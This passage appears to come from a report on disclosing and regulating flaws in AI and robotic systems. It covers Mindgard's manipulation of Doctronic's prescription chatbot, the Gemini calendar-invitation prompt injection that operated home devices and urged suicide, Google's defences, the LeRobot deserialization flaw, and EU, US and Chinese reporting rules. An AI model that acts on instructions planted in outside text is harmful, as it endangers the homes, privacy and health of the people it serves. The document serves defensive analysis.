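Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in Utah. He said the Utah system identifies the drug from the patient's medical records, can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases (MedCity News, *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, 2026). The system covers 190 drugs. Pavelle told Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026).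 Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

If Pavelle's description is accurate, his answer is strong, because those limits hold whatever text the chatbot produces, like the separate controller that keeps a delivery robot on the pavement. But he and the state are the only sources for that description, and neither has cited an outside attempt to break the Utah system. Pavelle also said that Mindgard had shown unsafe text only within a single session, but Mindgard reported that the note with the false dose was stored and carried into the same user's later conversations.

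Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had designed the safeguards with them in mind. The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Doctronic (2026) requires the company to update its cybersecurity regularly to deal with new threats. Doctors also review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI may renew prescriptions on its own (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*).

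The state's medical licensing board asked in April for the pilot to stop. The policy office answered that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the office later released for the first five months. Doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. These figures come from ordinary patients, so they don't show how the system would handle someone trying to deceive it.

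Doctronic handled the warning itself less convincingly. Mindgard sent its findings on 23 January, and an employee forwarded them to colleagues. Two days later an automatic message closed the case. Mindgard replied that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, but a second automatic message closed the case. Mindgard published on 3 March, 39 days after its report, and told Axios that the flaws were still there. It printed much of the text it had used, although CERT/CC advises against this for unrepaired products. Doctronic said that it welcomed responsible disclosure and tested its systems continually, but neither news report mentions a specific repair.

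### The FDA's two measures

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) sets out the agency's method for devices already on the market. It applies to machines such as infusion pumps and to software that counts as a medical device on its own. It contains recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law.

The manufacturer assesses exploitability separately from the severity of harm to the patient if an attack succeeds. The FDA suggests a tool such as CVSS for assessing exploitability and offers five levels for severity.

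| Level | Result for the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or a life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The names differ from those in SSVC, where a single patient's death is "critical". The theft of medical records does not count as patient harm here, although other laws protect the records.

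The manufacturer then places the flaw on a grid of exploitability against severity and decides whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled. A controlled risk is low enough to accept, given the protections already in place. The FDA wants manufacturers to choose one of the two categories even in borderline cases, but lets each define its own process for deciding.

The hypothetical hospital pump has an open maintenance service that lets anyone on the ward's network set a fatal dose, so the risk of patient harm is uncontrolled. If the pump works safely offline, the manufacturer can tell hospitals to disconnect it, which may control the risk before a patch exists. If the service revealed only patients' names, the risk of patient harm would be controlled, even if strangers could easily read them. If an attacker had to use a socket on the pump's casing to set the dose, exploitability would be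 lower, but the severity would still be catastrophic.

The FDA's method is less suited to weaknesses in AI models. When nobody knows how likely an attack is, conventional risk management for medical devices assumes a reasonable worst case, or simply that the attack will happen. The FDA accepts this approach but suggests using a scoring tool instead, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For AI models, the conventional approach seems safer because CVSS doesn't account for how often an attack succeeds.

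### What the 30-day and 60-day limits mean

Manufacturers can usually repair a flaw with a controlled risk through a routine update, without a special report to the FDA. They must report a flaw with an uncontrolled risk under the federal rules on corrections and removals of devices. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the flaw.
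2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the manufacturer tells its customers and users about it, identifies temporary protections and prepares a plan for the repair.
3. Within 60 days of learning of it, the manufacturer fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
4. The manufacturer belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices, and gives it any notices sent to customers.

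The 30- and 60-day periods are therefore conditions of the FDA's promise not to enforce the reporting rule, not independent legal deadlines for every flaw. A manufacturer that takes 70 days loses that promise, so it has good reason to hurry, but it has not broken the law merely by passing day 60. Both periods run from the day the manufacturer learns of the flaw, whether or not the finder plans to publish.

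### The binding duties in section 524B

Unlike the guidance, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is law. Since March 2023 it has applied to companies that ask the FDA to authorise a "cyber device". 24x7 Magazine's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance* explains that such devices generally contain software, connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

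The company must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of the device's security. It must supply patches on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The law does not set a deadline in days for either.

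Section 524B does not cover a device authorised before March 2023 unless its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. The 2016 guidance covers older devices too, but only as a recommendation.

Lee and colleagues argue that American and European rules neglect deliberate attacks and don't require adversarial testing of medical language models. This criticism is too sweeping for the FDA's treatment of connected devices. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the 3 February 2026 version of the agency's guidance on new applications, which deals specifically with cybersecurity. The 2025 version already covered threat modelling and security testing. The criticism is fairer for chatbots that never go through an FDA application.

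### Which chatbots fall outside the rules

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This definition excludes three broad groups of chatbots.

General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the regulator's oversight because their makers don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people use them that way. The models Lee and colleagues tested were of this kind. Chatbots that only encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example by suggesting exercise or better sleep, are exempt if they are unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

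Some chatbots for doctors are exempt too. To be exempt, they must not analyse medical images or signals from a device, and they must let the doctor independently review the basis for each recommendation. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA added that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a doctor only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. A doctor who can check the reasoning may catch altered advice, but is less likely to if an attacker has also invented the supporting studies.

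The exemption for doctors' software does not cover a chatbot that diagnoses patients or tells them which drug to take. On a plain reading, such a chatbot can be a medical device. The FDA has nevertheless left regulation of Doctronic to Utah. The agency told Politico in January that Doctronic's pilot was outside its regulatory purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene, although federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions.

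If the FDA had treated Doctronic's public chatbot as a device and the company had judged the risk uncontrolled, it would have had 30 days, until 22 February, to tell users and 60 days, until 24 March, to fix the problem. Doctronic could have argued that the risk was controlled, because a doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah and the company excludes opioids. But it would still have had to assess what a false dose of another drug could do to a patient whose doctor trusted the note.

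## Google's Gemini assistant: calendar invitations that operated a home

Lee and colleagues warned that a chatbot might follow harmful instructions in an outsider's text, but they did not test this. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested it on Google's assistant, Gemini, in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. Using only a meeting invitation, they made Gemini open a window, start a boiler and switch on lights in an apartment. Nobody was hurt, and they rated none of the attacks as life-threatening. Google added protections before the paper came out in August 2025, but these protections do not remove the weakness in the model.

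### From a meeting title to a window

Gemini consists of a central language model and several agents, which are programs that each work with one service. One reads the calendar, another reads email, and another operates household devices through Google Home. The central model receives the user's request, plans the steps and passes each one to the right agent. Google had foreseen part of the danger, so the agents could not call one another, and each returned only its answer to the central model.

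An attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user later asks Gemini about the week's meetings, the calendar agent fetches the titles and passes them to the central model, which treats the attacker's title as a request from the user. Because the central model is allowed to call the home agent, it can then operate anything the user has connected. In the household tests, the device responded only after the user's next ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant.

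The attacker needed the victim's email address, but not a password or access to the phone. The victim's calendar also had to accept the invitation. Google lets people accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have replied by email. Nassi and colleagues assume that most users keep the default setting. This is plausible, but they give no figures. They also note that a former friend or a colleague may already count as a known sender.

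### Fourteen scenarios and eleven demonstrations

The paper lists 14 scenarios and rates the risk of each twice, first without protections and then with the protections the researchers propose.

| Scenario | Evidence | Risk at first | Risk with the proposed protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user; stealing email | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
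| A worm that spreads by email | Argued from the email attack | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings | Demonstrated | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Argued from the spam attack | Very high | Medium |
| Starting the boiler; switching lights | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Abusive speech; locating the user | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting calendar entries; downloading a file | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
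| Disinformation stored in Gemini's memory | Another researcher's earlier work | Low | Very low |

Only three of the scenarios involve household equipment. Most of the others concern privacy or nuisance, and some of those demonstrations were narrower than their names suggest. The email attack, for example, leaked only the subject line of a message.

In the abusive speech attack, the assistant read out an invented medical diagnosis and encouraged the user to commit suicide. For someone already in crisis, this could well be the most dangerous of the 14 attacks, though the researchers rate its effect on safety as moderate, the same as switching the lights.

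### What "critical" means here

The researchers adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They rate an attack's impact on money, daily life, safety and privacy, and the highest of these ratings becomes its overall impact. They use five levels (negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical) instead of the standard's four. For likelihood, they score six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and take the average.

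| Factor | Typical attack | With the proposed protections |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| Action by the user | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating from very low to critical.

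The paper says that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. It lists 14 threats, and ten are in that range, which is 71%. Of the 11 scenarios that the team demonstrated, eight are in that range, which is 73%. The difference between 71% and 73% is trivial, and how the team arrived at the rating "critical" matters more.

On the safety scale, "critical" means the physical outcome can threaten life. The researchers' example is someone hijacking a moving car. They gave none of the 14 scenarios this safety rating. They rated the open window severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident at home. The privacy rating is higher, so it determines the result. On safety alone, the window would be rated very high, and the boiler and the lights would stay at high.

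Even the severe rating depends on a burglar, and the test did not include one. The team rated the boiler's physical effect as slight and described the loss mainly as wasted energy. It did not test whether the water could get hot enough to scald someone, or whether an open window in winter could harm a baby or a frail person. Those injuries are conceivable, but they depend on the thermostat, the weather and who is at home.

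"Very likely" describes how easy the attack is to attempt against somebody who has the right devices. None of the six factors covers how many households have connected a motorised window to Google Home. The paper also doesn't give an attack success rate. Videos show that each demonstrated attack worked, but not how often it failed.

The researchers devised the framework and set every score themselves. They wanted to overturn the belief that attacks on working AI products are impractical, and Yair works for SafeBreach, which sells security testing. However, their main result, that ten threats rate high or above, doesn't depend on generous scoring. If the typical attack scored one point lower on any factor, its average would fall to 2.33 and the four critical risks would become very high, but all ten threats would still be rated high or above.

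### The lower ratings are a forecast

With protections in place, no threat rates above medium. The abstract says that this reassessment is "in response to deployed mitigations" and then that Google deployed mitigations, so a reader could easily take the lower ratings for a test of Google's repair. They are the researchers' estimate of what five measures of their own would achieve:

- keeping each agent's working text separate from the others'
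- screening what goes into and comes out of each agent with fixed rules
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text
- asking the user before acting on material from outside
- limiting how many tools one request can set off

The team reasoned that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months to prepare. That may be right, but the team reports no attempt to break the protected system. The new average of 1.17 is also just below the limit of 1.2, so a single extra point would make the attacks "moderately likely". For example, if an attacker could prepare in under a month, the six medium risks, including the open window, would return to high.

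### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and sent videos. Google asked for 90 days, which would have ended on 23 May, and met the team online on 6 March. On 13 June it described its defences in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), where it thanked all three researchers and said it was still rolling out one of the main protections. By 26 June, 124 days after the report, it had told the team, in a statement for the paper, that the new defences had reached all users. Google has not published a date for each change.

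| Protection | What it does | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Separate trained models look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other material, and remove them before Gemini answers | They can miss wording unlike their training examples |
| Reminders | Extra text tells Gemini to keep to the user's task and ignore instructions in outside material | Gemini may still follow the stranger's text |
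| Link filtering | Gemini removes suspicious web addresses and does not load outside images | It does not protect a window or a boiler |
| Confirmation | Gemini asks before risky actions, including the control of devices | The user may approve without understanding the request |
| Notices | Gemini tells the user when a defence has stopped something | Users hear only about attacks that Google detects |

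Google had also trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of such attacks to make them more resistant. Some of these defences existed in some form before the repair, but according to the paper they were ineffective or not yet in use during the team's tests.

Requiring the owner's confirmation does the most to protect a home, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The window should stay shut until the owner agrees, however the stranger words the invitation's title. But the owner may be tired, distracted or used to tapping "yes". Owners who want firmer protection can disconnect the window from the assistant, and the researchers advise people to review which permissions they need.

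The other measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but Gemini still has to read strangers' text to be useful, and that text reaches the model in the same form as the owner's requests. Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Staff and outside researchers continually find new attacks, software generates variations of them, and Google retrains its detectors on the results. Google can change fixed rules, such as when to ask for confirmation, more quickly because they need no retraining. Later attacks support this view. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) and Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describe two that got past the new defences, one affecting home devices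 and the other private calendar entries, before Google strengthened its protections again.

Google says that it reran the original attacks and many variations, and that the defences held. That is the right test, but Google ran it internally and published no success rates from before or after the repair. Gavish says Google measures each defence by running simulated attacks with and without it, but the only percentage he gives is a 75% increase in the production of artificial test data. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the repaired assistant resists 90% of attacks or 99.9%.

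Google's wording also played down the finding. Its statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded attacks working on its live products. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, said the company fixed the issue "before it could be exploited", according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. He presumably meant exploited by criminals. Google is best placed to know whether criminals exploited it, but it has not published the evidence.

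### How Google's reward programme treats such a report

When the researchers filed their report, Google had no separate reward programme for AI flaws, which it had added to its Abuse programme in 2023. The programme's criteria (Google, 2023) excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting a harmful answer that anyone could find online. By contrast, the calendar attack gave a stranger a new ability, since an invitation could be used to open a window in someone's home.

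Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature and calls for protections around it. This is close to the difference between a software fault and a model weakness, and the calendar attack has elements of both. Nobody can patch Gemini's tendency to follow text, but Google added a confirmation step before the assistant operates a device.

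On 6 October 2025 Google opened an AI Vulnerability Reward Program and moved AI issues into it. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that security and abuse reports now share one reward table, and that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports a maximum payment of $30,000.

Press accounts seem to disagree about whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it as excluded, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intended). But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples of qualifying reports, and both use prompt injection. In one, planted text makes Google Home unlock a door.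 In the other, it makes the assistant summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

The two accounts are consistent if Google judges a report by what the attack does to a victim and not by the technique. Google pays nothing for getting Gemini to produce a forbidden answer in one's own conversation. It uses the term "rogue action" for planting text that operates another person's door, and the window and boiler attacks clearly belong in the same class. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data.

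The abusive speech is harder to classify. Google wants people to report concerns about content through the feedback function inside the product, which records the model version and other details that its safety staff need. That makes sense for an offensive answer that the model produces unprompted, but here an attacker chose the words and who would hear them. If Google treated this as a content issue, it would pay no reward for reporting an attack that could push a vulnerable person towards suicide, though it might pay one for reporting an attack that switched on a lamp.

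The AI programme is separate from Google's programme for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in October 2026 after a flood of invalid AI-generated submissions. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted to its main reward programme from 1 December 2026 if they earn at least $10,000. It will publish them no sooner than 30 days after the vulnerability is fixed. The announcement does not make clear whether this policy covers the AI programme.

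## Where AI flaws are reported, and when the law requires a report or a repair

Google explains which of its programmes handles each kind of flaw report. But someone who finds a flaw in a robot built from several companies' software often has to work out alone whom to tell, and may have to fill in a different form for each company. The main European reporting duties begin only when an attacker has used a flaw or someone has been harmed, so a researcher's demonstration usually doesn't trigger them. China requires makers to tell the government about any flaw they learn of.

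### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues, whose FLARE-AI paper defines "flaw" and "incident", compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Google and Anthropic have one each, and OpenAI has two. The others include those of CERT/CC, CISA and several public AI incident databases.

| Feature | Systems out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Accepts reports about any company's product | 8 |
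| Lets the finder stay anonymous | 3 |
| Allows public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordinates with other organisations | 8 |
| Asks whether the finder has published or soon will | 2 |

The shortest reporting form has 7 fields and the longest has 53. A long form discourages finders from reporting, but a short one can omit details the recipient needs to reproduce the problem. Most forms identify the model only by name, although developers told the team they also need the version and how the finder reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. A report about a robot would need still more detail, including the firmware version and whether an emergency stop or speed limit was active.

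Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know these channels existed, and even more did not know of CERT/CC or CISA. The team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. If the same planted text works against five companies' models, the finder may therefore have to write five reports, and a company that receives none may stay vulnerable.

The team picked the most prominently discussed systems, so the counts don't describe AI companies in general. None of the 12 belongs to a company that mainly makes robots, and at least one robot maker, Hypershell, refuses to accept reports.

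### A single report for several recipients

FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to end this duplication. A researcher might find, for example, that a false street notice can send the hypothetical delivery robot into traffic.

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and takes no submission, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.
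2. The form chooses its later questions to suit those answers. A prankster could use the notice, so it asks about malicious use.
3. The researcher names the affected products, and the form displays policies the flaw may violate and suggests recipients. Only six answers are compulsory, out of as many as 30.
4. The form produces a report that both people and other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download it without giving a name, and by default the site keeps no copy.
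5. If the researcher wishes, the system sends the report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

The robot's maker and the supplier of its model could then receive the same report on the same day. That would especially help with weaknesses in the model, since each company may think the other should deal with them.

The team has not measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination, so its effect in practice is unknown. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers who used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They complained about unclear terms and a missing "unknown" option, and the team changed the form in response. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but this does not commit them to repairing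 anything.

The experts also came mostly from North America and Europe, and none of the 32 organisations primarily makes robots, vehicles or medical devices. An easier form could bring recipients more bad reports as well as more good ones. Google had to suspend part of its open-source programme because of invalid AI-generated submissions, and a form that sends one report to many recipients could multiply that burden.

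### How a flaw in LeRobot became public

LeRobot is an open-source library for training and running robots, maintained by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A robot often lacks the computing power to run a large model, so LeRobot lets it send camera images and other sensor readings to a separate computer. A program on that computer, called the policy server, runs the model and sends back instructions for the robot's next movements.

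The two machines exchanged these messages in pickle, a format from the programming language Python that can contain commands as well as data. LeRobot opened the messages without checking who had sent them, and the connection had no login or encryption. An attacker who could reach the server over a network could therefore run any program on it. The robot's side of the connection had the same fault.

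The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher using the name chenpinji found the flaw first, and that Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found it independently. MITRE's CVE record, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), credits only Lobstein. The dates below come from these two sources and Hugging Face's release announcement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | chenpinji reports the flaw |
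| January 2026 | The LeRobot team acknowledges the risk |
| 6 February | VulnCheck reserves the number CVE-2026-25874 |
| 27 February | The flaw becomes public, according to the CVE record |
| 23 April | VulnCheck publishes the CVE record |
| 7 July | Hugging Face announces version 0.6.0, the release due to contain the fix |

The team replied in January that this part of the code was experimental and needed almost complete rewriting. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, added that "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now" because people had mainly used LeRobot for research. That helps explain the delay, but it is a weaker excuse for the flaw, because Hugging Face already knew that pickle was dangerous and had created a safer format, Safetensors, for that reason. Lobstein also points out that LeRobot's code contained comments that made a security scanner ignore the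 risky lines.

Version 0.6.0 came out 130 days after the flaw became public and about seven months after the first report. Careful users may have had an earlier remedy, though most users install finished releases. In GCVE (2026), a label from the US National Vulnerability Database marks a proposed change to LeRobot's code, number 3048, as a patch. The public discussion of the flaw is number 3047, so somebody probably proposed the repair almost immediately afterwards.

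Public records do not show whether the new release repaired the flaw. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* says only that a fix was planned for 0.6.0. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), describes new models, faster data loading and "hundreds of bug fixes" but does not mention this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, was last updated nine days after the release and lists no corrected version.

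All these records list 0.5.1 as the last affected version, which is consistent with a repair in 0.6.0. But VulnCheck set that limit before 0.6.0 existed, so it isn't evidence that anyone tested the new release. The CVE record lists the status of later versions as "unknown".

The announcement also tells people who need an older NVIDIA robot model to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1. That is the newest version known to be vulnerable, but the announcement includes no warning about the flaw, so someone who followed the advice could keep it without knowing.

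### A score of 9.3 that left out the robot

VulnCheck scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical) under CVSS 4.0. The vector records a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and none in any subsequent system. VulnCheck left the supplemental Safety label undefined. The score therefore covers the computer running LeRobot but not any robot connected to it.

| What the assessor records about the robot | Score |
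|---|---|
| Nothing, as published | 9.3 |
| High loss of integrity and availability in a subsequent system | 9.9 |
| The Safety value, added by the organisation using the robot | 10.0 |

The omission barely changes the score here, because control of the computer already brings it close to the maximum. But it means the published score is the same whether LeRobot controls a small desktop arm or the much heavier Unitree G1 humanoid, even though the danger differs.

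The security company Resecurity warned that an attacker could affect connected robots and create physical safety risks. This is a reasonable inference because the policy server determines how the robot moves. Lobstein confirmed the attack on version 0.4.3, but The Hacker News does not describe a test in which he used it to move a robot.

CISA judged that an attacker could automate this attack, but had not said the same of the Unitree Bluetooth flaw. The difference makes sense because an attacker can search a network for policy servers without being near the robots. On 30 September 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System nevertheless estimated about a 1% chance of attacks in the next 30 days, lower than its estimate for the Unitree flaw. The low estimate is plausible because LeRobot is a specialised tool that few attackers would look for, but it is no reassurance to a laboratory that has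 left a policy server open to the internet.

### The databases behind a CVE number

The US government pays for the CVE programme through a contract between CISA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it at the last moment by 11 months, to March 2026. The LeRobot record was published in April 2026, which suggests that the programme continued after the extension ended. The episode showed how much of the world's vulnerability reporting depended on one contract, and some members of the programme's board responded by setting up a foundation to seek other funding.

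Staff at NIST's National Vulnerability Database add scores and searchable lists of affected products to CVE records, and since early 2024 they have been unable to keep up. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have used, software the federal government uses, and a category of critical software defined by an executive order. Other entries stay in the database, but NIST may never analyse them unless somebody asks. NIST also said it would no longer routinely add its own score where the numbering authority had supplied one.

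The database includes an analysis of the LeRobot flaw, with a score of 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, so entries outside the obvious priorities can still be analysed. But a flaw in a robot lawnmower or window cleaner would ordinarily meet none of the three conditions until someone had used it in an attack. Without an analysis, the device's owner would depend on the description and score from the numbering authority, which is often the maker.

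Europe now has two vulnerability databases. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. According to the timeline in vuln.today's *LeRobot CVE-2026-25874* (2026), the LeRobot flaw received a European number ten minutes after it appeared in the American database. The other, GCVE, is run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre and lets participating organisations issue numbers without asking a central body.

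GCVE and the EU database provide a partial backup if the American service fails. However, GCVE's LeRobot entry is a copy of the CVE record with the American analysis attached, and the EU database also draws heavily on CVE. If the CVE programme stopped, Europe would still have its websites and numbering systems, but would have to replace much of the work that goes into the entries.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

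Unlike these databases, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can make companies report flaws. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to another device or a network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on sale. Cars and medical devices fall outside the Act because they have their own EU rules. In the United States, cars are subject to recall law and medical devices to FDA requirements.

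Two events trigger a report. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as a break-in at the maker that lets an attacker tamper with updates.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
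| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protection is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared platform, not to the public. The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and anything they can do to protect themselves.

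A researcher who takes over their own robot has the owner's permission and is not a malicious actor. According to the Act's preamble, makers need not report flaws found in good-faith testing, though they may do so voluntarily. Under these rules, Unitree would not have had to report the UniPwn attack merely because three researchers had demonstrated it.

The limit is sensible because a law that required a report within 24 hours for every flaw would swamp the authorities and create a large list of unrepaired flaws that would attract thieves. But the duty to report depends on what the maker knows. A company that keeps poor records of what its robots do may never obtain reliable evidence of an attack, so the makers that monitor their robots least may also have the fewest attacks to report.

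Whether a company must report an attack can depend on how the intruders got in. If the intruders who attacked Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in 2024 used the flaw in the PIN check, the same attack today would probably require a report. But Ecovacs attributed the intrusion to a password stolen from another website. If that had been the whole explanation, the intruders would not have exploited a flaw in the product, though the company might still have had to consider whether the intrusion was a severe incident.

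The duty to repair starts later, on 11 December 2027. From then, makers placing products on the EU market must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, provide security updates, and have a policy for coordinated disclosure with a contact address. A company in Hypershell's position could no longer simply turn researchers away. The Act doesn't set a number of days for a repair, so the meaning of "without delay" is open to argument when a machine's controls need careful testing.

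Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is largely exempt. A company that sells a robot containing LeRobot would be responsible for the flaw in its own product, whether or not Hugging Face is exempt.

A demonstrated flaw may require action sooner under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024. When authorities judge a product's safety, they must consider its protection against malicious outsiders if such people could make it dangerous. A maker with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must act at once and inform consumers and the authorities. On a plain reading, a test in which a stranger started a lawnmower's blades could trigger that duty before anyone had done it maliciously. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues demonstrated only control of the mower's message server, and whether that would trigger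 the duty is more open to dispute.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act concerns harm that has already happened. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. An incident is serious if the system led, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition does not exclude harm caused by an attacker.

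The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil later study of the cause. This rule matters for model weaknesses because retraining a model could remove the behaviour an investigator needs to reproduce.

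Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties for those systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect before those dates. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

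Article 73 would not require a report if a false street notice merely made a delivery robot swerve in a test. If the robot hit a pedestrian and broke her hip, the provider would have to report it, provided that the robot's AI was high-risk and the provider could see a likely link between the AI and the injury. The authorities would then learn of the weakness only after someone had been hurt.

### China's two-day rule

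Since September 2021, China has required any company that supplies network-connected products there to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rule applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, and whether or not a fix exists.

Under the rule, people in China who find a flaw also may not ordinarily publish it before the maker has a remedy, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. A researcher in China who found a flaw in a foreign robot could therefore tell its maker, but not CERT/CC. If the UniPwn finders had been working in China, they could not lawfully have published their attack when they did without first involving Unitree and the authorities.

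Foreigners outside China who find a flaw can publish it when they like, but if anyone reports a flaw to a Chinese company such as Unitree or Ecovacs, the ministry will probably receive it within two days, long before owners have a fix. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced a route by which such reports can reach organisations that work with China's main civilian intelligence service. No public evidence shows that the service has used a reported robot flaw in an attack.

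In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company's staff had reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to the software's foreign maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

A finder could keep the flaw from the state by not telling the maker, but then nobody would repair it. For most flaws in household robots, reporting seems the better choice, because owners certainly need a fix, while the risk that the state will use the flaw for intelligence is speculative. The better choice is less clear for robots that police or soldiers use. A finder who knows of such users might warn them at the same time as the maker, as the UniPwn finders say they tried to do with Nottinghamshire police.

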